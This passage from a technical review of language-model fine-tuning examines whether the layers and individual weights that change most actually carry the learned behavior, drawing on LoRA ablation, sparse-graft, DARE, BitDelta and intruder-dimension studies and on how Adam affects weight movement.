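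But the score runs from 0 to 1, so these effects are between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. The paper reports the same trend on other tests and models, which is somewhat reassuring. MMLU is a poor test here, though, because it mostly measures knowledge that the base model already has, so there may be little new behavior for any layer to carry. The swap experiments also leave out IFEval, which the paper uses elsewhere. IFEval tests instruction following, which is closer to what supervised fine-tuning is meant to teach.

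The size measurements and the swaps also involved different weight changes. The researchers measured the size of the changes in their own fine-tuning runs on a separate dataset, but the swaps were between the base and fine-tuned versions that the developers had released.

The paper's larger effects come from training only some of the layers. The researchers divided each model into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On grade-school math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent with adapters in a single inner segment and 28 percent with adapters in every layer. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 30 percent with adapters in the three inner segments, 27 percent with adapters in every layer and 22 percent with adapters only in the segment nearest the input. The 1-billion-parameter model scored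 13.5 percent with adapters only in the segment nearest the output and 19 percent with adapters in every layer.

Splitting the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model more finely, into tenths, gave similar results on a test of recognizing toxic text. Accuracy peaked at 47.7 percent with the adapters in the fifth tenth of the layers and fell to 38.2 percent with them in the last tenth.

These results show where training works best, but they don't show where ordinary training puts the behavior. Restricting training to the middle layers forces the new behavior into them. When every layer can change, training may put much of the behavior in the late layers, even though the middle layers would have worked better. The lower score with adapters in every layer would fit that explanation. To settle the question, researchers would need to take a fully trained model, revert the late changes in one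 copy and the middle changes in another, and give both copies a math test.

In a version of the restricted-training experiment, Abbes and colleagues first measured which layers a LoRA adapter changed most on a given task, then trained new adapters in only the most-changed layers or only the least-changed ones. They did this for six transformers and ten tasks, with four different numbers of trained layers each time. The most-changed layers gave the better task score in only 23 percent of comparisons for Llama models and 29 percent for Qwen models. Most of the differences were small. On average, the most-changed layers scored 0.025 lower in Llama and 0.005 higher in Qwen.

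A separate experiment by the same researchers helps explain this. It measured perplexity, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct text. After training on a task, transformers had an average perplexity on it of 1.71 with adapters in the most-changed layers and 2.00 with adapters in the least-changed ones. So adapters lower the training loss more when they are in the layers that change most, as the gradient argument for the size view predicts. Apparently, this advantage does not extend to answering questions correctly.

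What the models learned in the most-changed layers was also easier to lose. When Abbes and colleagues trained the same layers on a second task, perplexity on the first task rose to 3.24 times its previous value for models trained in the most-changed layers and 2.33 times for those trained in the least-changed ones. They conclude that training on successive tasks changes the same narrow group of late layers and partly overwrites what the models learned earlier.

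### Layers that the pretrained model depends on

The main result in Abbes and colleagues concerns a different kind of importance. For each task, they ranked a model's layers by Necessity (the damage from bypassing the layer) and by Plasticity (the size of its update), and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. This is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average over ten tasks is the model's Necessity-Plasticity Alignment:

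$$\text{NPA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t=1}^{10} \rho\big(\text{Necessity}_t,\ \text{Plasticity}_t\big).$$

The researchers computed it for transformers and for state-space models such as Mamba, which carry information through the text in a running state instead of using attention. They measured the updates from LoRA fine-tuning and, for most of the smaller models, also from fine-tuning all the weights.

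| Model | Layers | Alignment, LoRA | Alignment, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | not run |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
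| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | not run |
| Mamba, four models | 24–64 | +0.22 to +0.28 | +0.11 to +0.41 (three models) |

In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that changed most tended to be those that could be bypassed in the pretrained model with the least damage. The alignment between change and damage averaged −0.39 in this group. Fine-tuning mostly changed layers near the output, whereas bypassing a layer did the most damage near the input. In the two largest transformers, the relation disappeared because fine-tuning also substantially changed some early layers. In the Mamba models, the alignment was positive, and the regions with high change and high damage partly overlapped.

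The first layer accounts for much of the damage in transformers, with 62 percent of the total Necessity score on average and 94 percent in Qwen3-1.7B. It does not explain the negative correlation by itself, since leaving it out only changed the average correlation for the smaller transformers from −0.39 to −0.35. Dividing each update by the size of the original weights did not change the overall pattern either.

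In another control, Abbes and colleagues compared attention with attention and MLP with MLP, because the bypass removes a whole layer but a LoRA adapter may change only some of its matrices. The correlations were −0.58 and −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.07 and +0.15 in Qwen3-8B. The negative relation in Qwen3-8B is therefore fragile, and the result for Llama models is more secure.

A single model can contain both patterns. Zamba2-2.7B has 45 Mamba layers and 9 layers with attention. The attention layers, 17 percent of the total, received 36 percent of the LoRA update but account for only 10 percent of the Necessity score. The model's overall alignment of +0.05 does not show this contrast.

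The negative correlations do not show that large changes do little, because Necessity concerns the pretrained model and not the new behavior. Suppose a model's early layers work out what the prompt means and fine-tuning does not change them, while the late layers change a great deal and contain everything the model has learned about writing in capital letters on request. This model would have a strongly negative alignment, yet the size view would be correct for it. Testing the size view would require reverting each layer's update and measuring what the fine-tuned model loses.

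The correlations do rule out using "important" more loosely, because the model may be unable to work without a layer whose weights changed little, including when it performs the new behavior. A researcher who bypassed whole layers of a fine-tuned transformer would probably find that the behavior depended most on early layers, and could wrongly conclude that training had put it there.

### Removing an adapter one layer at a time

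LoRA makes it easy to revert a layer, because removing the layer's adapter restores its base weights exactly. Several studies have done this, but only one of those discussed here also reports how large the adapter was in each layer.

The LoRA adapters in *FRAMES2LORA* (Suri, Baskar and Manocha, 2026) are unusual because a second trained network, called a hypernetwork, produces each one from a video in a single step. With the adapter attached, a 2.2-billion-parameter model can answer questions about the video without having the video in its input. To see which layers mattered, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to a reference description of the video. Some early layers had relatively large adapters, but removing them made little difference. Removing the adapter from several later layers lowered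 the probability more.

Suri and colleagues plot the mismatch but give no correlation, so its strength is unclear. Removing one layer at a time can also miss redundant changes, as in the earlier example of two attention heads that can each perform the task alone. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by exchanging 16 outer layers at once.

In the same video adapters, size predicted the importance of directions much better than the importance of layers. Each adapter has rank 16, so it has 16 directions per matrix, each defined by two vectors. The researchers ranked the directions by the product of the two vectors' norms, kept only some of them, and scored the model's descriptions by their word overlap with reference captions. The score was 0.056 with no adapter and 0.126 with all 16 directions.

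| Pieces kept | Largest | Random | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.113 |

The largest piece alone recovered almost half of the improvement, and the smallest alone recovered none. But the largest piece was not necessary. The other 15 together scored 0.132, slightly above the full adapter, although the confidence intervals overlap. The same piece ranked first for all 500 videos in the test. Suri and colleagues suggest that it may encode a general habit of writing captions and little about the particular video. If so, a large change can improve the score a lot by itself without containing what distinguishes one adapter from another.

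Such a common part can be large in adapters made from written instructions. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) studied a hypernetwork that turns documents describing a skill, such as how to review code, into adapters for Qwen3-8B. The average cosine similarity between adapters for different skills was 0.88, and subtracting the average adapter left only 11.6 percent of their squared size.

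They then translated each adapter's strongest output directions into words from the model's vocabulary. The subtraction raised the share of an adapter's top 40 words that appeared in its source document from 40 to 73 percent. After the subtraction, 11 percent appeared in other documents. The norm of such an adapter in a given layer therefore mostly measures what all the adapters have in common, and the information about the particular skill is in the small remainder.

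Adapters from ordinary training may have much less in common, as those for Kshirsagar's two chess models did. A hypernetwork produces all its adapters with the same weights, which probably makes them more alike. The general point still holds for any behavior that is only a small part of what training changed. For example, an adapter trained on customer-service dialogues may contain large changes for tone and format and a small one for when to offer a refund. The layers that changed most may then be the wrong ones to examine for the refund policy.

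The other adapter studies measured how weight changes affected the model's output, but not how large the changes were. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from another model in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. The adapter has less than 0.03 percent as many weights as the model, yet it achieved 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. Removing it from one layer at a time changed the model's next-token probabilities most at layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 of 64. Removing it from later layers generally had a larger effect than removing it from earlier ones.

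At rank 1, it is easy to see how size and effect can come apart. The adapter for a matrix consists of two vectors, $b$ and $a$, and it adds

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the matrix's output for an input $x$. Its Frobenius norm is $\|b\|\,\|a\|$, the same for every prompt. Its effect also depends on $a^\top x$, a single number that is large only if the input points in the direction of $a$. Two adapters with the same norm can therefore behave very differently. One may be active on almost every token, while the other responds only to something rare. One of the adapter's components, for instance, consistently responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step.

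The experiment also bears on Kshirsagar's finding that the change in a chess model was concentrated in the MLPs, especially the gate matrices. In the rank-1 adapter, MLP components had a larger effect than attention components, and gate-matrix components had the largest effect on average. Removing all the MLP components left the model scoring below the base model on one of the three tests, whereas removing all the attention components left it better than the base model. Together, the findings mildly support treating the size of the change in a type of matrix as a sign of its effect, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither measured both size and effect.

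In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA-7B, a 32-layer language model fine-tuned with LoRA to rank search results. They tested it on 50 queries, each with one relevant passage among 100. The score is close to 1 if the relevant passage ranks near the top. The base model scored 0.199 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.911.

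The researchers left the MLP adapters on throughout and varied only the attention adapters. When they removed these from a window of six layers, the score dropped most for windows in the middle of the network, especially layers 13 to 18. When they kept attention adapters in only one window, the best windows were between layers 10 and 18. These raised the score more than 0.4 above the base model's, which is over half of the full improvement of 0.712.

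This last figure overstates the effect of those attention changes because the base model has no adapters, so the difference also includes everything the MLP adapters contributed. A fairer baseline would be the model with only its MLP adapters. The removal tests do not have this problem, and they also show that the middle layers matter most. In a second version of the model, trained to rank longer documents, the most important layers were roughly 7 to 16.

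We don't know whether RankLLaMA's middle layers also have the largest attention adapters. Abbes and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the late layers most in the smaller Llama models they studied. If the same is true of RankLLaMA, which is built on an earlier Llama model, its largest changes and its most important ones are in different layers. The adapters for both RankLLaMA and the rank-1 reasoning model are public, so computing their norms layer by layer would take little work. Comparing those norms with the results of both experiments would test the size view.

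Knowing a layer's depth is no substitute for such tests, because the location of the most important changes varied by task. The changes that mattered most were in the middle layers for the speed of programs and the ranking of search results, and closer to the output for reasoning and describing videos. Some of this variation may come from the measurements. Ward and colleagues, for example, counted any shift in next-token probabilities, including shifts unrelated to better reasoning. But the results give no reason to expect one region of the network to carry most trained behaviors.

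### How strongly size predicts importance

How closely the size of a layer's change tracks its importance depends on the kind of importance. For the pretrained model's dependence on a layer, correlations are available, and most are modest. The average for transformers with up to 14 billion parameters is −0.39, which means that the layers that changed more tended to be those the pretrained model depended on less. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which here is about 15 percent. That share reaches 55 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, and is close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. It is about 6 percent for the Mamba models, where the layers that changed more tended slightly to be those the pretrained model depended on more.

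The evidence on the effect of the changes themselves comes from two models and does not include a correlation coefficient. In the 32-billion-parameter coding model, layers that changed by almost the same amount had effects ranging from none measurable to about four times their proportional share, although the changes were slightly larger in the region that mattered most. In the 2.2-billion-parameter video model, some of the larger changes were in layers that mattered little. Both results suggest that the size of a layer's change only weakly predicts its effect. Neither model had gone through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the behavior studied, so the strength of the relation is still unknown for the most common kind of fine-tuning.

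## Do the individual weights that changed most carry the behavior?

A layer holds millions of weights, so its total change can hide a few changes that produce most of the learned behavior. Experiments on individual weights seem to contradict each other. In some, a few thousand weights recover nearly everything that fine-tuning taught a model. In others, researchers discard nine tenths of the changes at random, or make every change in a matrix the same size, and the model performs about as well as before.

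### A few thousand weights

In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in masked words, on 13 classification tasks. For each task they looked for a mask with at most $k$ ones that gives the grafted model the lowest loss $L$:

$$\min_m \; L(\theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta), \qquad m \text{ has at most } k \text{ ones}.$$

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers let each entry take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted the entries by gradient descent for 100 steps. The search began with the 0.001 percent of weights that had changed most (about 850) and could expand to 0.01 percent (about 8,500).

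With 4,096 training examples per class, these grafts kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. On four tasks, the researchers also grafted the same number of weights chosen at random, and the same number with the highest Fisher information, which are roughly the weights with the largest squared gradients in the pretrained model.

| Score, percent | All changes | Learned 0.01% | Highest-gradient 0.01% | Random 0.01% |
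|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| News topic | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Are the two questions duplicates? | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

Grafting the weights that changed most also worked much worse than grafting the learned set, especially when the sets were small. We would expect this from the first-order formula, because ranking weights by the size of their change ignores the gradient, and ranking them by Fisher information ignores the change.

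Ranking by size helped somewhat by supplying the starting set, but if a set grew to the limit, about nine tenths of it came from outside that starting set. The search also worked without one. The researchers trained one model on eight datasets at once, began each search from an empty mask, and still found a small region for each task, with little overlap between regions. Such a model has only one set of weight differences, so ranking by size gives the same list for all eight tasks and can't show which changes serve which task.

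The changes outside the learned set do have effects, some of them bad. A model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question scored 62.1 percent on a related task about pairs of statements, while the 0.01 percent graft scored 80.1 percent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.01 percent figure. First, a graft shows that the other 99.99 percent of the changes are unnecessary for the task, but not that the chosen ones are necessary. Second, searching for a mask is itself a kind of training, so the mask may partly create the skill it is supposed to locate. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to keep takes about 125,000 bits, which can hold plenty of information about the task. The math program of Vergara-Browne and colleagues took only 4,358 bits.

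The grafted and fully fine-tuned models gave the same answer for 95.3 percent of the sentiment test sentences. Two classifiers with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on about 86 percent, so the graft seems to reproduce some of the fully fine-tuned model's particular mistakes, though some sentences are probably hard for any model. Running the same search on randomly shuffled weight changes would be a better check.

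It is also uncertain how far the result generalizes. GPT-2 needed 0.05 percent of its weights, and RoBERTa needed 0.03 percent when it had about ten times as much training data. More seriously, the main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. Models trained on a single task with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, had no sparse grafts that worked well unless training included a small penalty on the total absolute change in the weights. The model trained on eight datasets had such grafts even with AdamW and no penalty.

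Later work concentrates behaviors deliberately. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) learns masks on the weight difference to compress a behavior into a small set of components, and keeps everything else at its base values. This is useful for switching the behavior off later, but it provides little evidence about where ordinary fine-tuning would have put it. Arora and colleagues' search for weights to revert is more informative about ordinary training.

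### What merging methods assume about size

A second line of evidence comes from people who had a practical problem. They had several models fine-tuned from the same base and wanted one model with all the skills. Task arithmetic, the simplest method, adds up the models' task vectors $\Delta_t$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_t \Delta_t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Changes from different tasks can cancel each other, so many methods first thin out each vector. TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets the smallest changes to zero, holds a vote on the sign of each remaining entry, and averages the values that agree with the winning sign. The first step relies on the size view, at least in the weak form that small changes are dispensable.

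Other methods make different assumptions about which weight changes to keep. Model Breadcrumbs, which *Merge and Conquer* (2026) applies to multilingual models, removes the smallest and the most extreme changes. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) keeps the largest changes in each matrix, but keeps fewer where a small fraction of the entries are much larger than the rest. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) merges the task vectors from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning vector is much larger, and entries in the two vectors often have opposite signs. Keeping only the largest entries of each vector greatly reduces these conflicts.

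The results of merging don't clearly favor keeping the largest changes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that plain task arithmetic improved steadily as it combined more models, while TIES stayed close to the base model's performance. In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2024), Yu, Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a math model that solved 64.2 percent of grade-school math problems. The merged model solved 66.3 percent with task arithmetic and 15.8 percent with TIES. When they added a code model to the merge, TIES did better on the same test, solving 62.6 percent against 58.5 for task arithmetic.

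These merging results are weak evidence about which weights carry a behavior. TIES's failures could come from its sign vote, and dropping a change can improve a merged model because the change interferes with another model's skill, even if it matters for the skill its own model learned. Removing changes from a single model is a cleaner test.

### Why random dropping works

Yu and colleagues ran that test with a method called DARE, for "drop and rescale". It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, about a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times its original size. Dropping 90 percent of the changes hardly affected performance in a range of fine-tuned models, and a 70-billion-parameter math model still worked well with 99 percent dropped. In most comparisons, DARE worked better than keeping the same number of the largest changes.

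A short calculation explains how this is possible. Take one output of one weight matrix. Fine-tuning shifts it by

$$h = \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th input and $c_j$ is the contribution of one weight's change. Let $k_j$ be 1 if that change survives and 0 if it doesn't. After dropping and rescaling, the shift is

$$\hat h = \sum_j \frac{k_j}{1-p}\, c_j.$$

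Since $k_j$ equals 1 with probability $1-p$, its average cancels the rescaling factor, and the average of $\hat h$ is exactly $h$. The variance of $k_j$ is $p(1-p)$ and the drops are independent, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat h) = \sum_j \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\, c_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j c_j^2.$$

Random dropping therefore preserves the shift on average but adds noise. The noise matters less when many changes contribute to the shift. Suppose 1,000 changes all push an output the same way, 100 of them by 2 units and 900 by 1 unit, for a total of 1,100. With $p = 0.9$ the variance is $9 \times 1{,}300 = 11{,}700$, so the typical error is about 108 units, or 10 percent. If a single change supplied all 1,100 units, random dropping would produce 0 nine times out of ten and 11,000 the rest of the time.

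Keeping the largest tenth of the changes in the first case preserves only 200 of the 1,100 units. Multiplying those changes by ten, as DARE would, gives 2,000, which is far too much. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to combine the two ideas. After they removed the smallest 70 percent of changes from a 7-billion-parameter math model, rescaling the rest lowered its score on grade-school math from 46.7 to 0.4 percent. *Decouple before Integration* uses a milder correction that restores only the original norm, which in the first case would multiply the remaining changes by 1.8.

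So the success of DARE is evidence that the effect of fine-tuning on a typical output is the sum of many small contributions. It is not evidence that most changes are useless, because DARE has to scale up the remaining changes to make up for the ones it drops. Without this rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40 percent of the changes noticeably hurt performance.

### When random dropping fails

The noise formula also predicts DARE's failures, because making all the changes ten times larger makes the noise ten times larger while the signal from the pretrained weights stays the same. Yu and colleagues saw DARE fail this way on a 13-billion-parameter coding model. The model's weights mostly differed by less than 0.0002 from those of Code Llama, its immediate starting point. Many differed by more than 0.01 from those of Llama 2, the model Code Llama was built from, and this difference also included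 further training on 500 billion tokens. Dropping only 10 percent of the differences from Llama 2 reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 percent to zero.

*DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives a high-probability upper bound on the error. For drop rates above one half, the bound grows with the square root of the variance above. At a drop rate of 99 percent, three 7-billion-parameter math models that had solved between 55 and 66 percent of the problems solved none. A rescaling factor below $1/(1-p)$ makes the shift too weak on average but reduces the noise. With such a factor, the same models solved between 20 and 36 percent.

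Deng and colleagues also compared dropping changes at random with selecting them by size in a model that had changed a lot, with an average change of 0.017. Before dropping, the model solved 64.5 percent of grade-school math problems. The third column of the table shows WANDA, which multiplies the size of each change by the typical size of its input and drops the changes with the smallest products.

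| Share of changes dropped | Smallest dropped | Smallest change × input dropped | Random | Random, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| 30% | 61.0 | 62.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 32.0 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the changes are large, keeping the largest ones works far better than keeping the same number chosen at random. This is the best result for the size view at the level of single weights.

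The result looks different if we count squared change instead of the number of weights. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the smallest half holds only about 7 percent of the squared change, and removing that half lowered the score by 17 points. Removing a random 10 percent of the changes removes about 10 percent of the squared change, and this lowered the score by 12 points. These results give no sign that small changes contribute less than their share of the squared change. They may contribute more, though the gap is small and this is one model. Sorting by size is a good way to choose which changes to keep in this model, but mostly because the largest changes make up most of the squared change.

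The training penalty can also favor either keeping random changes or keeping the largest ones. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, another small model, with a penalty on the squared changes, which keeps them all small. With 99 percent of its changes dropped at random, the model scored 88.2 percent on sentiment, compared with 51.0 percent for a model trained without the penalty. A penalty on the absolute changes, which tends to leave a few large ones and many near zero, made keeping the largest changes work better. The same kind of penalty restored sparse grafts in Panigrahi and colleagues' AdamW models.

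### Large weights and large changes

Yu and colleagues also dropped 10 percent of the fine-tuned weights themselves, and a 13-billion-parameter math model's score fell from 64.2 to 0.4 percent. Dropping the changes made by fine-tuning did far less damage. They take this difference to confirm that fine-tuning unlocks existing abilities and does not introduce new ones.

A simpler explanation, based on the noise formula, is that the weights are much larger than the changes. If a typical weight is 0.02 and a typical change is 0.0002, dropping 10 percent of the weights and rescaling the rest adds about ten times as much noise as dropping 90 percent of the changes and rescaling the rest. The model would therefore tolerate the loss of weights less well than the loss of changes, even if fine-tuning had taught it something entirely new.

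People easily confuse a weight's size with how much training changed it, because networks have long been pruned by removing their smallest weights. Even size is an unreliable guide to a weight's importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

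A third measure is relative change, which divides each weight's change by its starting size. Going from 0.5 to 0.501 and going from 0.0001 to 0.0011 are both changes of 0.001, but the first is an increase of 0.2 percent and the second an increase of 1,000 percent. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reports that the top 1 percent of weights accounted for 70.59 percent of the total relative change in one model. Much of that concentration can come from ordinary changes to weights that started near zero.

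### One bit per weight

If the sizes of individual changes carried much of the behavior, erasing them should do serious damage. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, erased them by keeping only the sign of each change and giving every change in a matrix the same size:

$$\hat\Delta_{ij} = \alpha \,\text{sign}(\Delta_{ij}), \qquad \alpha = \text{the average of } |\Delta_{ij}| \text{ over the matrix}.$$

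They then tuned the single number $\alpha$ for each matrix so that the compressed model's outputs matched the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text. For comparison, they kept only the largest singular-value components of each weight difference and tuned them similarly. The table gives scores before and after tuning for the chat version of Llama 2-7B. The base model scored 39.0 on truthfulness and 13.6 on math, and the chat model scored 45.3 and 22.7.

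| What remains of the weight difference | Truthfulness | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and one size per matrix | 41.1 → 45.0 | 18.3 → 20.2 |
| 16 largest directions | 42.6 → 42.4 | 7.1 → 5.1 |
| 128 largest directions | 43.9 → 43.3 | 17.8 → 11.8 |

Before tuning, the one-bit version recovered 34 percent of the gain in truthfulness and 51 percent of the gain in math. After tuning, which adjusted only one number per matrix, it recovered 94 and 73 percent. The overall strength of each matrix's change therefore matters much more than which weights in the matrix changed most, and the average size is not quite the right strength.

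Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, replaced the sizes of the weight changes with random numbers around the matrix average, keeping the signs. The result performed about as well as the one-bit version. Moving the average away from its true value could hurt performance.

These experiments used fine-tuned models from 2024 and earlier. *D-QRELO* (2026) reports that existing compression methods fail on models fine-tuned with large datasets, because more data makes the weight changes larger and more varied. To address this, it adds a low-rank correction to the one-bit version. Like the random-dropping result, the finding that the sizes of individual changes hardly matter may therefore hold only for fairly light fine-tuning.

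### Edits of similar size with different effects

Tang and colleagues also ran a test that more directly separates the size of a change from its effect. They divided a fine-tuned model's weight changes into two groups, multiplied one group by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and adjusted the other in the opposite direction to compensate. The model still solved 74 to 76 percent of grade-school math problems when they grouped the changes at random or by sign. But when they grouped them by the sign of the product of each change and its loss gradient, the score fell to 27 percent with a factor of 0.9 and to almost zero with every other factor.

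The edits were probably of similar size in all three versions, so the collapse must depend on which changes were edited together. Tang and colleagues give a first-order argument that random grouping mixes helpful and harmful changes, whose effects cancel, while grouping by the product makes the effects add up. This explains the collapse for factors below 1, which weaken the changes that lower the loss. Factors above 1 strengthen those changes, so the first-order estimate predicts an improvement, but the model still collapsed. Many small coordinated edits evidently took the model beyond the range where the estimate is reliable.

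*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP models on image classification and kept only the changes in the attention value and output matrices, which hold about a sixth of the weights in a standard transformer layer. This recovered between 48 and 82 percent of the improvement in loss. Ten random sets with the same number of weights in each layer recovered between 26 and 61 percent, always less than the value and output matrices on the same task. The total size of the retained changes varied between sets, so the test shows that location matters when the number of weights is fixed, but not whether it matters when the total amount of change is fixed.

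On one task, all ten random sets recovered between 55.4 and 55.6 percent of the improvement. The sets share so few weights that they would be very unlikely to agree this closely unless the improvement came from a very large number of changes.

### Large new directions

A weight difference can also be large along a direction that can't be seen in any single weight. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. In models trained with LoRA, some of the strongest singular vectors had low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. They almost never appeared among the ten strongest singular vectors in fully fine-tuned models or in a LoRA model with a rank of 2,048.

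Intruder dimensions are an obvious place to look for what a LoRA adapter learned, since they are both strong and new. To test this, the researchers took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value $\sigma$ and vectors $u$ and $v$, and scaled it by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^\top.$$

In a Llama 2 model trained on math, reducing the intruders to 30 percent of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent and undid a third of the forgetting, which is the damage fine-tuning did to the model's other abilities. Scaling down original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Across training runs of RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

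So some of the most noticeable changes in these models were mainly side effects. The task may still need part of them, because the experiment left 30 percent of their strength in place. Forgetting also has other causes, since full fine-tuning usually caused more of it without intruders.

The definition also has a weakness, since it can count a mixture of the original vectors as an intruder. In a matrix with 4,096 singular vectors, a new vector that mixes all of them equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 to each. *VeFA* (2025) notes that low similarity between individual vectors need not mean lost knowledge, and instead defines intruders as vectors outside the space that the original vectors span.

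*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its predictions were within a factor of two for 82 percent of layers. It then compared interventions with the same norm in different layers. Layers above the predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it, so changes of equal size can have very different effects, at least on forgetting.

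### How a few weights and a random tenth can both be enough

Sparse grafts suggest that the behavior is concentrated, while random dropping and one-bit compression suggest that it is spread out. A made-up example shows that both can be true of the same model. Suppose fine-tuning makes 100 million changes, all the same size, and their effects on a behavior add up. If 50.15 million push toward the behavior and 49.85 million push against it, the net effect equals that of 300,000 changes that all push toward it.

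A search for a small sufficient set can pick 300,000 helpful changes, 0.3 percent of the total, and recover the whole behavior. Dropping 90 percent of the changes at random and rescaling the rest also recovers it, with a typical error of 10 percent according to the variance formula. The changes are all the same size, so one-bit compression loses nothing and ranking them by size would be pointless. The model contains 167 separate sets of helpful changes that would each be enough, so finding one would not show that the behavior is located in that set.

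Real weight changes differ in size and interact, and in heavily fine-tuned models the largest ones clearly matter more than an equal number chosen at random. But the example shows why a sparse graft alone is weak evidence that the behavior has a single location. A stronger test would exclude the first set of changes that a search finds, then search the rest for another set that works as well.

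## What determines how far a weight moves

The case for looking at the largest weight changes rests on a single small step of plain gradient descent, in which a weight's share of the squared change equals its share of the improvement. Real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with a different optimizer and often with weights in a low-precision format, so how far a weight moves depends on much more than how useful the move is.

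### Adam makes the steps nearly equal

Most developers train language models with an optimizer called Adam, or with its variant AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, called momentum, and a running average of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it then changes the weight by

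$$-\eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants slightly below 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a weight's gradient has the same value $g$ at every step. Then $m$ settles at $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ at $|g|$, so each step has size $\eta$ however large or small $g$ is. A weight with a steady gradient of 1 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 move equally far, but their effects on the loss differ a thousandfold. With a learning rate of one millionth, 1,000 steps give these totals:

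| | Gradient 1 | Gradient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Change, plain gradient descent | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Reduction in loss, plain gradient descent | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| Change, Adam | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reduction in loss, Adam | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Under plain gradient descent, the two weights' squared changes differ by a factor of a million, and so do the reductions in loss, as they must if the size view is right. Under Adam, the changes are equal, so they don't show which weight mattered. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step in proportion to its value, so even a weight with no gradient moves.

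The choice of optimizer makes a large difference to how far weights move. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems by reinforcement learning with four optimizers. They counted the weights that changed by more than 0.00001 and averaged the model's scores on six math and science tests.

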